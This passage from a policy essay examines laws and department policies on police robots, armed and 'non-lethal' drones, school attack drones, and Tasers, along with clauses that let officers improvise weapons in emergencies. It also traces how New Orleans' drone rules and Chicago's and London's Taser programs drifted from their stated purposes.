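A Massachusetts bill introduced in 2023 would have covered the pinning as well. Gizmodo's *Massachusetts Wants to Ban Gun-Wielding Robots* describes a ban on making, selling or using robots with mounted weapons, and on using robots to threaten or physically restrain people. The bill would also have required police to get a warrant before sending a robot onto private property, except in an emergency. Even this bill had exceptions for defense contractors and police bomb squads. The ACLU of Massachusetts supported it, as did Boston Dynamics, which makes the dog-shaped robot Spot. The bill died at the end of the 2023–2024 session.

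California's legislature passed a similar bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in the fall of 2024. He argued that police need to be able to "sometimes use remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force". This objection to the bill's breadth doesn't explain why police would need to kill people with robots. He might have signed a ban limited to deadly force, though his stated reason doesn't commit him to that.

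New York State lawmakers have proposed bills that treat police in opposite ways. The Responsible Robotics Act, announced in 2025, would ban people from mounting weapons, including stun guns and chemical agents, on robots and drones, and from selling or operating armed ones. It would also forbid civilians to use a robot to restrain anyone, with penalties of $25,000 to $100,000. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* reports that the bill exempts defense companies and some police use but would require police to disclose when they deploy such a robot.

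Another New York bill would ban armed police robots and unarmed ones that "may potentially cause injury". Read literally, that could include almost any robot heavy enough to be useful. The 400-pound robot that New York police tried out in the Times Square subway station had cameras and a help button, but it could have broken someone's foot by rolling over it. The 2021 city bill avoided this problem by banning dangerous uses instead of machines that might be dangerous.

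Lawmakers elsewhere have proposed different limits. A Montana bill would have stopped anyone, including police, from putting guns or swords on robots, and a Rhode Island bill would have stopped police from acquiring robot dogs and drones, even unarmed ones. None of these bills had passed when Popular Science reported on them.

### A bill to allow some armed drones

The De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act would make it easier for police to use the exception in section 363. Senator Jim Justice introduced the Senate version in 2026. According to his office, the FAA would run a pilot program for police drones carrying non-lethal weapons, such as Tasers, in emergencies like active shootings and hostage-takings. SWAT teams could apply for authorization through a streamlined process. Justice says the drones would protect officers "without ever needing to use deadly force".

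The National Police Association, an advocacy group, endorsed the House version in April 2026 but described it very differently. It called the devices things "like cameras and sensors" in its statement, published by The Droning Company as *The National Police Association Endorses De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act* (2026). It also claimed that the 2018 law generally keeps police from using drones in federally regulated airspace, but Section 363 restricts only armed drones. Police in Chula Vista, California, had already sent camera drones to more than 16,000 calls by 2023, according to Isaacs and colleagues, so police would hardly need the bill if it covered only cameras.

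Anyone drafting a ban on lethal weapons also has to decide which weapons are non-lethal. Even a weapon designed not to kill can be deadly in some uses, so if the FAA approves devices by type, it will still need rules on where and against whom police may use them.

### Whether to ban less-lethal force as well

Guariglia argued in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (June 2026) that a ban like San Francisco's is too narrow. EFF wants lawmakers to cover drones and ground robots together and to forbid police from using either to cause any bodily harm, including by collision, pepper spray, rubber bullets or Tasers. It also wants cities and states to stop buying weaponized machines and to restrict multipurpose ones so that they aren't used to cause harm.

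The ban on buying is the easiest of these to check, because a purchase leaves an invoice. But it would have made no difference in Dallas, where police already owned an unarmed robot and some explosives. Only the restriction on multipurpose machines would have mattered there.

Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project told Governing that his team supports a moratorium on the use of force by robots. He can imagine cases where arming a robot would be appropriate, but thinks nobody has the evidence yet to justify it. In the meantime, the project would let robots touch people only in circumstances such as a rescue.

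Isaacs and colleagues give a further reason to treat robots more strictly than officers. Rules that restrain police, such as the requirement to get a warrant before searching a home, should usually apply to robots too, since the search is just as intrusive. Other rules give police powers because officers may be in danger. For example, an officer may pat down someone he has stopped to check for weapons. A robot doesn't need that protection, so lawmakers should first ask whether they want robots to do the job at all.

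Newsom and Justice assume instead that an officer without a less-lethal robot would have to go into danger, and might then shoot someone. EFF worries about encounters where police would otherwise have waited or kept talking. Each could be right about some encounters, so the effect on injuries would depend on which kind was more common. American police have used robots for force too rarely to tell which is. A pilot program could help answer this if police had to record what they would have done without the drone, though officers might answer in ways that favor the program. A complete ban would avoid injuries caused by the drones but would also prevent anyone from collecting this data.

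### Pepper gel and collisions in school hallways

Some American schools are installing drones meant to attack a gunman. Some reports call the Austin company behind them Campus Guardian Angel, and others call it Mithril Defense. The two are apparently one operation, since they have the same chief executive, Justin Marston, and the same first customer, Deltona High School in Florida.

Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, describes the plan for Deltona, a school with about 1,700 students. The school would keep 39 drones, each about the size of a pizza, in armored boxes in the hallways. When a teacher pressed an emergency button, professional pilots in Austin would fly the drones toward the attacker, aiming to reach him within 15 seconds. The pilots could make the drones emit high-pitched chirps, shoot pepper balls or ram him.

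By July 2026, at least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado were due to get the system. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* reports that the drones can also spray pepper gel and hit a person at 60 miles an hour. Florida and Georgia each put roughly half a million dollars into their pilots. A US House committee has urged the Justice Department to let schools spend some federal safety grants on "non-lethal drone systems". Nobody has yet used the drones in a real shooting.

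Whether such a drone is armed depends on the feature and the definition. The pepper gel would be a chemical irritant under the Illinois ban, but might not be dangerous enough for section 363. The drones also carry lances for breaking windows. A lance could badly injure a person at high speed, so it is arguably a "dangerous weapon" under the federal definition, whatever its intended use.

The collisions fit the definitions least well, although they may be the most dangerous feature. A one-kilogram drone flying at 60 miles an hour has about three times the energy of a 90-mile-an-hour fastball, and a blow like that to the head could cause serious injury. But section 363 depends on what the drone is carrying, and in a collision the drone itself does the damage. It is also uncertain whether a ban enforced by an aviation agency extends to a drone that never leaves a school hallway.

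Private operators are another gap. The Illinois ban binds police agencies, so a company could apparently do in a Chicago school what the city's police may not. New York's new offense applies to companies and could cover both the gel and the collisions, but a contractor hired by a public school could argue that it was acting for a local government and was therefore exempt. EFF cites the school drones as a reason to act, but a ban that names only police would not cover them either. Lawmakers could close this gap by including anyone who operates a drone on a public body's behalf.

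Rupprecht lists Florida among the states that ban weapons on drones. Florida's legislature still funded the school pilot, so lawmakers presumably either don't consider these drones armed or think an exception covers them.

A school attack is also where a complete ban is hardest to defend. If a drone can really reach a gunman in 15 seconds, few parents would object to it hitting him. Marston argues that most of the shooting happens in the first two minutes, usually before police arrive. But the drones can't fly through closed doors, and several teachers may press their buttons at once from different parts of the building. Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, worries that a pilot could mistake a fleeing student or a police officer for the attacker. EFF adds that a gunman may shoot at the drone and hit people running away behind it. The demonstrations EFF has seen used stationary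 mannequins, which can't test for these problems.

### Axon's paused Taser drone

Axon, which makes the Taser, had a similar idea in 2022, when it announced a Taser-armed drone as a response to mass shootings. Many members of its ethics board resigned, worried that the drones would stun innocent students or that hackers would misuse them. Axon halted development, and in the summer of 2026 EFF and The Philadelphia Inquirer still described the project as paused or halted.

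Isaacs and colleagues reported in 2023 that Axon still considered the idea an option. By then Axon had also bought a company that sells a drone with a "sound distraction system", which fires five blasts of 165 decibels each. A handgun shot measures about 140 decibels. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so each blast has roughly eighteen times the sound pressure of the shot. A person standing next to the system might reasonably consider it a weapon, despite its name.

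### Limits set by manufacturers

Axon's pause was the company's own decision, so the company can reverse it. Boston Dynamics goes further, with terms of sale that prohibit weaponizing its robots. The ACLU of Florida has praised a manufacturer's threat to revoke the license of any customer who arms its robots. But that penalty, like a fine, comes after someone has broken the rule. Police who want a robot with a rifle can also try other manufacturers, because Ghost Robotics has already built one for the military.

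Skydio, one of the largest suppliers of police drones in the United States, has moved away from such restrictions. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, said in 2026 that the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones. He called it "ultimately misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to write such bans. Bry was answering a question about the military, but EFF infers that Skydio won't restrict police customers either.

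A manufacturer can also design a tool so that the harmful use is difficult or impossible. If Oakland's bomb-disposal attachment had accepted only blank shells, the police and their overseers wouldn't have had to negotiate over live rounds. A department that issues light plastic flashlights has less need for a rule against hitting people on the head with them. These limits work even when an officer is frightened or has forgotten the policy.

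This works best when the harmful use needs a feature that the useful one doesn't. A robot's arm is a much harder case, because a claw that can carry a telephone to a barricaded man can also carry a bomb. The school drones have the same problem with speed. Energy rises with the square of speed, so capping them at 30 miles an hour would cut the energy of a collision to a quarter, but they would take about twice as long to cross the building. Software could instead slow them only near a person. The drones would still arrive quickly, but the company would have to give up ramming, one of the features it sells.

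## Allowing for improvisation in emergencies

An officer can't always rely on her department-approved weapons. Taser probes may catch in a thick coat, or she may drop her baton in a struggle. Many departments therefore have an *improvisation clause*, a policy passage that lets officers use an unapproved tool or method in an emergency.

The *Model Use of Force Policy* (2022) from Stanford Law School's Center for Racial Justice reviewed nearly a hundred policies. Most generally prohibited hitting people with objects such as flashlights but allowed it in exigent circumstances. The details differ a good deal, and they determine how much freedom an officer has.

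### Four versions of the clause

The table compares the Stanford model with three clauses from police agencies: the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Improvised Weapons or Techniques* (2024), the Unified Police Department of Greater Salt Lake's *Use of Force* (2024) and the Minneapolis Police Department's *Authorized and Prohibited Force Options* (2026).

| Text | Trigger | What it covers | Standard that still applies | Duty to stop, report or explain |
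|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department | "Emergent circumstances" in which approved options are "impractical or ineffective" | "Improvised weapons or techniques" | "Objectively reasonable, proportional, and reasonably appear necessary" | None in the clause; the general policy requires notice to a supervisor and a written report |
| Unified Police Department of Greater Salt Lake | Officers "reasonably believe" that the department's tools would be "impractical or ineffective" | "Any improvised device or method" | "Reasonable", and only as much as "reasonably appears necessary" | None in the clause; the general policy requires a report by the end of the shift |
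| Minneapolis Police Department | Officers "lack an approved intermediate weapon as an alternative" | "Improvised weapons" | "Objectively reasonable, necessary, and proportional" | None in the clause |
| Stanford Law School | "Rare and exigent circumstances", no authorized option that would work, and an "articulable compelling need" | Objects used for "striking or jabbing" | Necessary and proportional, against someone who is attacking or trying to attack | Switch to an authorized option "as soon as possible"; tell a supervisor immediately; justify each strike |

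The Minneapolis text has been in force since January 1, 2026. The Salt Lake text is a revision dated July 1, 2024. Los Angeles County published its clause on July 19, 2024, but delayed putting it into effect until deputies had been trained. The policy is probably in force now, because the online manual's page for the *Preamble to the Use of Force Policy* has no notice of the delay, although the clause's own page still does. The Stanford model is a trial version and applies only to departments that adopt it.

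### Ineffective tools and imminent threats

An officer's tools can be "impractical or ineffective" without an imminent threat to anyone, though the two often occur together. Suppose protesters are sitting in a doorway with their arms linked, and an officer finds the usual ways of moving them too slow. In Greater Salt Lake, his belief that the department's methods were ineffective could be enough to let him improvise, as long as the force was reasonable. The clause adds that officers may find it "more effective or reasonable to improvise", which could cover an officer who has working tools but prefers something else.

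The Los Angeles clause contains the same phrase about tools but applies only in "emergent circumstances". The department's *Use of Force Terms Defined* limits these to situations where a reasonable person would think an action necessary to prevent either imminent physical harm or the escape of someone who poses an imminent risk of harm. The officer in the doorway couldn't meet that condition. But the definition is in a different part of the manual, so a deputy who had read only the clause might take "emergent" to mean little more than "unexpected". The department's rule for its jails, *Authorized Use of Force*, sets a different condition, allowing "any available weapon or instrument" in exigent circumstances.

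Minneapolis's *Use of Unauthorized Weapons* (2007) allowed officers to use an "improvised weapon of opportunity" if an imminent threat required its immediate use, but did not include any standard for the force itself. *Use of Force Control Options* (2020) kept that condition and added the department's general standards, including proportionality. The current version no longer requires an imminent threat and instead requires that the officer lack an approved intermediate weapon, such as a Taser, pepper spray or a baton.

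The change made the clause stricter about available tools but less strict about the danger required. An officer with a usable baton on her belt may not pick up a brick, however urgent the situation, but an officer without one may do so even if nobody faces imminent harm, provided the force is necessary and proportional.

### The case for an exception

Greater Salt Lake's policy leaves officers discretion on the ground that "no policy can realistically predict every possible situation". Borden (2016), in *Use of Force*, drew on his work as a force instructor with the police in Henderson, Nevada, to make the same argument. He argued that in a fast and violent struggle, a trained technique may be unsafe or unlikely to work, and an officer worried about breaking policy may hesitate. Borden had also served as an expert in arbitrations over fired officers, and he blamed some of the firings on policies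 that matched each level of resistance to a level of force too mechanically.

His suggested wording forbids techniques that officers haven't trained in, but lets them improvise in a "dynamic and rapidly evolving situation" if they explain the need and describe what they did. He expected officers who knew of this wording to act more decisively and reasonably, but this was his judgment as a trainer, and he offered no data for it.

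The Stanford drafters were more concerned that an officer who has lost her baton and may not improvise a replacement might shoot. They considered and rejected a 2020 Miami order that banned "the calculated use of a flashlight as a weapon" without an exception for emergencies. Their argument is persuasive when an attack is serious enough to justify shooting. In a less serious attack, the officer can't lawfully shoot, so her alternatives are to use her hands, back away or wait for help. The risk of gunfire is therefore a better reason for an exception limited to serious attacks than for a general one.

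### Whether the exception undoes the list

A department's list of approved weapons is useful because someone has chosen the weapons, trained officers to use them and set rules on where to aim. If the condition for improvising is too loose, an officer can set all of that aside whenever she thinks something else would work better. That may happen often, since a baton is awkward in a narrow hallway and pepper spray can drift into her own eyes. If such drawbacks make a tool "impractical", officers can treat the list as only a recommendation.

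All four texts still require in some form that the force be reasonable, which is the usual reply. That requirement would stop an officer from breaking a man's arm because he refused to leave a shop. But the Constitution already required reasonable force before the department wrote its list, so the department wouldn't need the list if that requirement were enough.

The list also limits officers to tools whose effects they know. An officer who correctly judges that a situation calls for moderate force may still use far too much when using an unfamiliar object.

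Greater Salt Lake's definition of deadly force makes this problem worse because it covers only force "reasonably anticipated and intended" to create a substantial likelihood of death or very serious injury. An officer who doesn't know what an object will do may neither anticipate nor intend such an injury, so a blow that nearly kills someone could not be subject to the strict rules on deadly force. Los Angeles County avoids this by defining deadly force according to the risk it creates.

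A clause in departmental policy also cannot override a statute. Los Angeles deputies, for example, couldn't rely on their department's clause to arm a bomb-disposal robot without the approval that AB 481 requires.

### A fire extinguisher after a failed Taser

Suppose a police officer arrives at an office and finds a man beating a security guard with a metal bar. She fires her Taser, but the probes catch in his coat and have no effect. A fire extinguisher hangs on the wall beside her. She could spray its powder in the man's face or swing it at his arm. She also has a pistol, but the guard is directly behind the man.

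In Los Angeles County, the danger to the guard would count as an emergent circumstance. The Taser has failed and a bullet might hit the guard, so those options are ineffective or impractical. If she has pepper spray, she needs a reason for not using it. She may hit the man's head only if deadly force is justified, and it could well be, because he may be about to kill the guard.

Under the department's full *Use of Force Policy* (2024), she must then tell a supervisor as soon as it is safe and normally write a report before going off duty. The policy sorts force into categories for review. The most serious category includes improvised weapons, but only if the incident also meets one of the category's other criteria, such as a broken bone or a blow to the head with an object. Listing improvised weapons therefore does not affect how an incident is classified. If the extinguisher only bruises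 the man's arm, the incident falls into the same category as a bruise from a punch.

She would easily qualify under Greater Salt Lake's clause, because she can reasonably believe that her tools are ineffective and the situation is changing by the second. If she swings the extinguisher, the department treats it as a strike with an impact object, which a commander must review, but the clause doesn't require her to explain why she didn't try her other tools.

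Minneapolis is stricter. Its uniformed officers who carry a gun must generally also carry pepper spray and either a Taser or a baton. After the Taser fails, she should still have the spray and would have to use it instead of the extinguisher. If the can is empty, she may use the extinguisher. If the can is full but the man is wearing safety goggles, it is unclear whether she "lacks" an alternative, because the spray won't work. A supervisor would probably accept that a useless weapon is no alternative, but the officer has to guess this while the man is still swinging the bar.

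Under the Stanford model, the clause covers striking or jabbing him with the extinguisher, but not spraying the powder. She may strike him only if she has used up her authorized options, doesn't have them, or believes they would fail, and that belief must fit the information available to her. She must aim at his arms or legs unless deadly force is justified.

The officer must also switch back to an approved tool as soon as possible, for example when a colleague arrives and hands her a working Taser. Los Angeles deputies must reduce their force once they have control of someone, but that rule doesn't require them to change tools while the person is still fighting.

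Suppose the guard rolls clear and the officer has a safe shot with the pistol. Because the pistol is an approved weapon and would probably work, the Los Angeles, Salt Lake and Stanford clauses, read literally, would rule out hitting the man's arm with the extinguisher, even if the officer could lawfully shoot him. Surely nobody intended this, least of all the Stanford drafters, who wanted fewer shootings. Minneapolis avoids the problem by requiring only that officers lack an approved *intermediate* weapon, a category that excludes pistols.

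### The same officer with thirty minutes to plan

Now suppose the guard has escaped and the man is alone with the bar in a locked office. The officer spends thirty minutes planning, then decides to break in, spray him with the extinguisher and hit him with it if he resists.

The Los Angeles clause would no longer apply, because nobody faces imminent harm. It could apply again if the man attacked her as she came through the door. But when the department judges force, it considers how much time a deputy had to decide, and it counts the deputy's own conduct before the force as part of the circumstances. The sheriff's reviewers could therefore fault her for not using the half hour to get another Taser, even though *Barnes* left open whether such earlier conduct counts in constitutional cases.

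The plan would fail under the Stanford model too. A half-hour delay is hard to call exigent, and a man alone behind a locked door isn't attacking anyone. The officer would also have had time to find out what equipment her colleagues could bring, so she would find it harder to claim that no authorized option would work.

In Greater Salt Lake, the clause might still apply because the officer can continue to believe that her tools are ineffective. Only the clause's reference to "rapidly unfolding conditions" counts against her. Other parts of the policy tell officers to consider how much time they have, whether they could gain more, and whether a less harmful alternative is available. A reviewer could use these factors to find the force unreasonable even if the officer had satisfied the clause.

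The current Minneapolis clause has no time condition. The half hour matters only because a colleague could bring a baton or another Taser in that time, and the officer would then have an alternative. The 2007 and 2020 versions would have ruled out the plan directly, because they required a threat that made immediate use of the weapon necessary.

None of the four clauses requires officers to ask a supervisor before improvising, even when they have time. This is a serious omission because an improvised plan may develop over minutes or hours, as it did in Dallas, which gives someone more senior time to question it.

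### Writing a narrow clause

A department could write a narrower exception by combining parts of these texts. The exception could apply only when physical harm is imminent, as in Los Angeles, because waiting is dangerous in those cases. It could also borrow a limit from the Takoma Park Police Department's *Use of Force*, which allows officers in exigent circumstances to use other objects "to protect themselves or others". That wouldn't cover an officer who merely wants to finish an arrest sooner.

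The clause would also require that no approved option would work. To avoid the problem with the pistol, it should compare the improvised weapon only with approved options that are no more dangerous. It should say that a tool that is present but useless doesn't count as an option. Stanford's requirement that the officer's belief fit the available information would make it harder for officers to claim that no approved option would work when improvising was merely convenient.

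The officer should choose the least harmful improvised option likely to succeed. She could hold the extinguisher across her chest and push the man away from the guard, or swing it at his arm, before considering a blow to his head. Since she has never trained with it, she should also prefer a use whose effects she can predict. Throwing it is hard to control and might hit the guard.

Permission to improvise should end when the danger ends, or earlier if an approved tool becomes available. The Stanford model also forbids officers to carry unauthorized impact weapons. Without such a rule, an officer could routinely carry an unapproved object and call it improvised each time she used it.

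A supervisor should promptly review every improvised use of force, including those that injure nobody. The reviewer needs to know which approved tools the officer had, why they wouldn't work and how long she had to decide. Los Angeles County bans "boilerplate" language in force reports. Such a ban would help here, because a phrase like "I feared for my safety" gives the reviewer none of this information. If the officer had time to consult someone but didn't, the reviewer should also find out why.

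Borden might object that this is too much to remember in a fight. But to act lawfully, the officer already has to judge the danger, her alternatives and how much force to use, and the review comes after the fight. Some officers might still hesitate, and someone could be hurt as a result. Departments can reduce that risk by having officers practice what to do when a Taser fails, and by requiring them to carry a second intermediate weapon, as Minneapolis does.

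## Noticing when a tool outgrows its purpose

An officer who hits someone with a fire extinguisher has plainly done something unusual, and a supervisor can ask her about it the same day. *Drift* is harder to notice because it happens gradually. Officers may start using a tool for purposes nobody approved, the department may relax its written rule, or the tool may gain new abilities while its name and inventory entry stay the same.

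### Drones sent to minor calls

In 2018, police in Chula Vista began sending drones to 911 calls, an approach now called "drone as first responder". The drone takes off from a rooftop or docking station and streams video to officers before they arrive. Police need an FAA waiver to fly one beyond the pilot's sight. According to EFF, over 1,000 public safety agencies had one by February 2026, though some hadn't started a program. The FAA simplified its process in April 2025 and issued more waivers in the next ten months than in the previous seven years.

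Police departments first promoted drones for high-risk situations, such as calls about an armed suspect. But EFF cites an analysis of Chula Vista's program which found that the drones often went to low-risk calls about loud music, homeless people or mental health. The Lens' *NOPD floats ‘Drone as First Responder’ model, raising privacy concerns* (2026) quotes an earlier EFF report, which complained that police justified drones by citing terrorism and violent crime and then used them for "innocuous calls".

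Whether this is drift is debatable. Chula Vista meant its drones to answer 911 calls from the start, and some residents might prefer a drone overhead to an armed officer at the door. But a city council that bought drones because of gunmen may never have considered whether it wanted a camera over a noisy party.

New Orleans is a clearer case because its police had a list of approved uses. The New Orleans Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS / Drones)* (2024), a chapter of its operations manual, lists a dozen approved uses, including storm damage, missing persons, large public events and searches for fleeing suspects. In *Policy & Data Review of NOPD Drone Usage*, written for the activist group Eye on Surveillance and the ACLU of Louisiana, Romero and Whittington (2026) examined records of flights from January 2025 to January 2026, including one in response to a "HOMELESS PERSON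 BLOCKING THE SIDEWALK".

Nothing on the list obviously covers that call. The police superintendent could approve other uses in writing before a flight, so this one may have been authorized. But for most flights, the records the department released give no details of the incident, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how often officers went beyond the list.

### Tasers for Chicago's patrol officers

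Police departments often present Tasers as an alternative to guns. McKinney (2015) reported for Reuters that Chicago's mayor, facing protests over fatal police shootings, was doubling the city's Tasers to 1,400 as part of a plan to limit lethal force. But an officer can also use a Taser instead of grabbing someone's arm or talking for another ten minutes.

*The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) studied an earlier expansion in Chicago. Until March 2010, only sergeants and field training officers carried Tasers. The department then gave about 400 to patrol officers, aiming for one in each car. Its policy allowed officers to use Tasers against people who actively resisted or attacked, but not against those who passively refused to cooperate.

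The two economists compared the change in patrol officers' use of force with the change among sergeants, who had Tasers throughout. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a rise in crime. They used 36,112 force reports from 2005 to 2015 and split the period after the expansion in two, because the department bought a new Taser model and retrained its officers in late 2012.

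| Monthly incidents per 100 officers | January 2005 to February 2010 | March 2010 to August 2012 | September 2012 to December 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers, Taser | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Patrol officers, firearm | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Patrol officers, all force | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Sergeants, all force | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |

In the first two and a half years, patrol officers' monthly rate of force rose by 0.53 incidents per 100 officers, while the sergeants' rate rose by 0.25. Ba and Grogger attribute the difference, about 10% of the patrol officers' original rate, to the Tasers. The evidence is weak, because a difference that large would turn up about one time in ten even if Tasers had no effect.

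After the retraining, Tasers reduced total force by an estimated 14%. Patrol officers were using force about as often as before they had Tasers, so the estimated reduction comes from a rise in force among sergeants. The reduction is real only if force among patrol officers would have risen in the same way without Tasers. The two groups' use of force had moved in parallel before 2010, which supports that assumption but can't prove it for later years.

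In this later period, Tasers replaced both more serious force, such as baton blows, and milder force, such as holds. The replacement of milder force fits the worry that officers use Tasers when less force would be enough. But Chicago officers had to report the mildest force only if the person was injured or claimed to be, so the data leave out many of these incidents.

Ba and Grogger found no significant change in the use of guns, and reached the same conclusion in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019). Shootings are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The 2018 estimate for the later period was a fall of about a third, which could easily be due to chance but would matter a great deal if real. The study therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that Tasers reduce shootings.

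An earlier training experiment, which Ba and Grogger cite, was more encouraging. When role-players posed a potentially lethal threat, 7 of 32 officers with Tasers used their guns, compared with 17 of 32 without Tasers. Officers may choose differently on the street, where they could be killed if a Taser fails.

### A Taser trial in London's financial district

The presence of Tasers seems to have increased other kinds of force in the City of London, the capital's financial district. Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019) ran a trial there with the local police from June 2016 to June 2017, which they report in *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”*. They randomly chose 400 shifts to include an officer with a Taser and compared them with 400 shifts without one.

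Officers carrying a Taser used force 48% more often than officers on shifts without Tasers. Colleagues without Tasers on the same shifts used force 19% more often, and the increase across the whole police force was 23%. Yet officers drew a Taser only nine times in the year and fired it twice, according to the University of Cambridge. Almost all the extra force was of other kinds, which could be as mild as handcuffing.

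The researchers think the sight of a weapon makes some suspects more aggressive, and that officers respond with more force. They suggest hiding the Tasers. The trial can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that officers with a Taser nearby feel safer and step in sooner. Ariel acknowledged that the study doesn't show how officers made their decisions.

The researchers also point to assaults on officers, which doubled from three to six, but this is much weaker evidence than the overall increase in force. If each of the nine assaults had been equally likely to happen on either kind of shift, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. PoliticsHome reported that the Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, objected that the City force is small and unusual. The force has fewer than 700 officers. Most British police don't carry guns, so the trial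 also can't show whether Tasers would replace guns.

### New Orleans' rule on armed drones

In New Orleans, the written rule itself changed. The police department's drone manual took effect on February 7, 2024, and stated that drones "shall not be equipped with weapons of any kind". The department said that the US Justice Department and the monitor of the city's court-supervised police reforms had stated the day before that they had no further concerns about the manual.

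404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* reports that two years later, on April 16, 2026, the city council questioned police about their proposal to expand their drone program in the French Quarter. When Councilman Freddie King asked whether those drones, or any already in use there, were armed, Captain Samuel Palumbo answered, "No."

On June 24, the council voted 4 to 3 to spend $250,000 on the expansion. The police had told the council that the new drones would not be armed. But around that time, the department's website carried a new version of the manual, the New Orleans Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS / Drones)* (2026), dated June 21. The new version banned weapons on drones only "without prior approval, in writing, from the Superintendent of Police".

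Eye on Surveillance noticed the wording and began calling council members. The document disappeared from the website on June 30. A version dated July 1 bans "weapons or hazardous materials of any kind", which is slightly stricter than the 2024 rule.

The department told 404 Media that the earlier versions were drafts "presented for review" and that it would not arm its drones. It didn't explain how or why it had published a draft. The June document has a revision date and isn't marked as a draft, so an officer who downloaded it could reasonably have thought it was in force.

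Nothing indicates that the department armed a drone, and Palumbo's answer may have been accurate. But King had asked about equipment, and the change concerned who could authorize it. The June wording would have let one official lift the ban for any purpose, without an emergency and without notifying the council. Federal law would still have required FAA authorization for a drone carrying a dangerous weapon.

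The June manual also relaxed several other rules, which attracted less attention.

| Subject | 2024 manual | June 2026 manual |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of flights | By a captain or someone more senior | By any supervisor, with no such requirement for first-responder flights |
| Uses not on the list | Only with the superintendent's written approval before the flight | With the superintendent's written approval, at no stated time |
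| Help for other police agencies | Under a written agreement approved by the superintendent | Allowed without one |
| Calls for service | Not on the list | On the list, including calls where "no life or property is threatened" |
| Review | Quarterly review and annual report, both public | Flight reports on a public dashboard, with exceptions for security and privacy |

The entry on calls for service would cover the homeless person on the sidewalk. A department can erase its drift this way, by adding what its officers already do to the list. That may be the right decision if the council or the public has considered the new use, but an unannounced revision gives them no chance to consider it.

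The change to the review requirement remained after the sentence on weapons was removed. According to the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local watchdog group, critics objected that the July 1 version had dropped the quarterly review. A dashboard is quicker than a quarterly summary and covers individual flights. But under the 2024 review, someone also had to determine whether each use complied with the manual, and the June version did not assign that job to anyone.

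### New abilities for old equipment

A drone's camera can become a license plate reader with little extra software. EFF reports that Flock Safety, a police technology company, quietly made this change to its drones in 2025. A council that had approved ten camera drones would still have ten drones, but they could now record which cars were parked outside a clinic or a union meeting.

Other companies added features in the same year. EFF (2025) describes a partnership to add three-dimensional mapping, and new models that can launch and fly to a call with little human help. One operator can supervise several drones at once, so a department can fly more often without hiring more pilots. Hardware upgrades include thermal cameras and even tear gas. Isaacs and colleagues mention similar changes to ground robots, such as software that recognizes faces or detects an open window.

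Purchasing rules catch some of these changes, such as a tear-gas attachment, which has to be bought and installed. They may miss a software update that arrives under an existing contract, or a new function that the hardware could already perform. Romero and Whittington note that the camera on New Orleans' Skydio drones can read a license plate from 800 feet.

A rule about a function works better here than a rule about a drone model. Both the 2024 and June 2026 versions of the New Orleans manual ban facial surveillance during drone flights, so the ban would still apply if the manufacturer later added the software. Neither version mentions license plate readers. Durham, North Carolina, has tried to write broader rules. *N.C. City Sets Strict Limits on Police Drones, Cameras and Surveillance Data* (2026) reports that the city adopted limits on drones, artificial intelligence and data sharing,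 but only after approving a $16 million contract with Axon.

Upgrades can also remove a harmful function. Older Tasers have a "drive stun" mode, in which the officer presses the device against someone to cause pain without firing the probes. A draft of the Chicago Police Department's *Taser Use Incidents* (2025) bans drive stuns and notes that the department's current Tasers can't perform them.

### Records that make drift visible

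A department can't detect drift unless it records more than how often officers use a tool. In the City of London, a count of Taser firings would have shown two in a year. The researchers found the increase only because they had records of all uses of force and comparison shifts.

Chicago's force reports include the suspect's resistance, the officer's response and any injuries, and a supervisor has to approve them. A department can use these records to check whether officers have started using Tasers on people who resist less, but only if someone reviews them. From 2009, the city's outside oversight agency investigated Taser incidents only if they involved a death, a serious injury, a minor or a person over 64. A gradual spread to healthy adults who suffered no lasting harm would not have triggered an investigation.

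The most useful record for drones is a log of each flight's purpose. New Orleans required one in 2024, along with the name of the supervisor who approved the flight, a summary of what happened and an assessment of whether it worked. Romero and Whittington examined about 1,000 flight records from the following period. The type of incident was missing from 78.7% of them, and both the supervisor's approval and the summary were missing from 94.1%. A later batch of 187 records, from January to March 2026, had no incident details and no longer included a column for the supervisor.

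Both groups want the city to suspend the program, and they were still waiting for paper forms that might fill some of the gaps. Someone may have approved the flights with blank fields, but a reviewer couldn't have used this data to separate permitted flights from the rest, which was the purpose of the log.

Public reports let outsiders do some of the checking. *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026) reports that the city council voted unanimously in August to require quarterly public reports on drone flights. On August 31, the groups presented their findings to a council committee, and Councilmember Lesli Harris said the city should seriously consider suspending the program. The police released their dashboard the same day. It shows each flight's route, time, case number and type of use, according to Axios' *NOPD releases drone use map amid calls for program suspension*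 (2026).

Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick dismissed the critics as "a minority voice", citing a survey in which most residents supported the department's use of new technology. Such a survey can't show whether officers kept to the approved uses. A resident who supports police drones because they find missing children may know nothing about the flight over the sidewalk.

If the department uses a single category for "calls for service," its dashboard doesn't distinguish a shooting from a blocked sidewalk. Recording the approved purpose the officer relied on and the urgency of the call would be more informative, because a rise in minor calls would then show up within months.

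None of these records would show a change in the rule. In New Orleans, activists found the change by reading the manual on the website. A department could make changes easier to find by keeping old versions online, marking each change and sending revisions to the council before they take effect.

### Approvals that expire

A tool can outgrow its purpose more easily when permission to use it lasts until someone objects. If the approval expires, the department has to ask for it again and lacks permission until it is renewed. California's AB 481 works this way for military equipment, requiring a yearly vote informed by the police department's annual report. The New Orleans manual has no expiry date, so a council member who wanted to stop the drones had to build a majority against a program that was already running.

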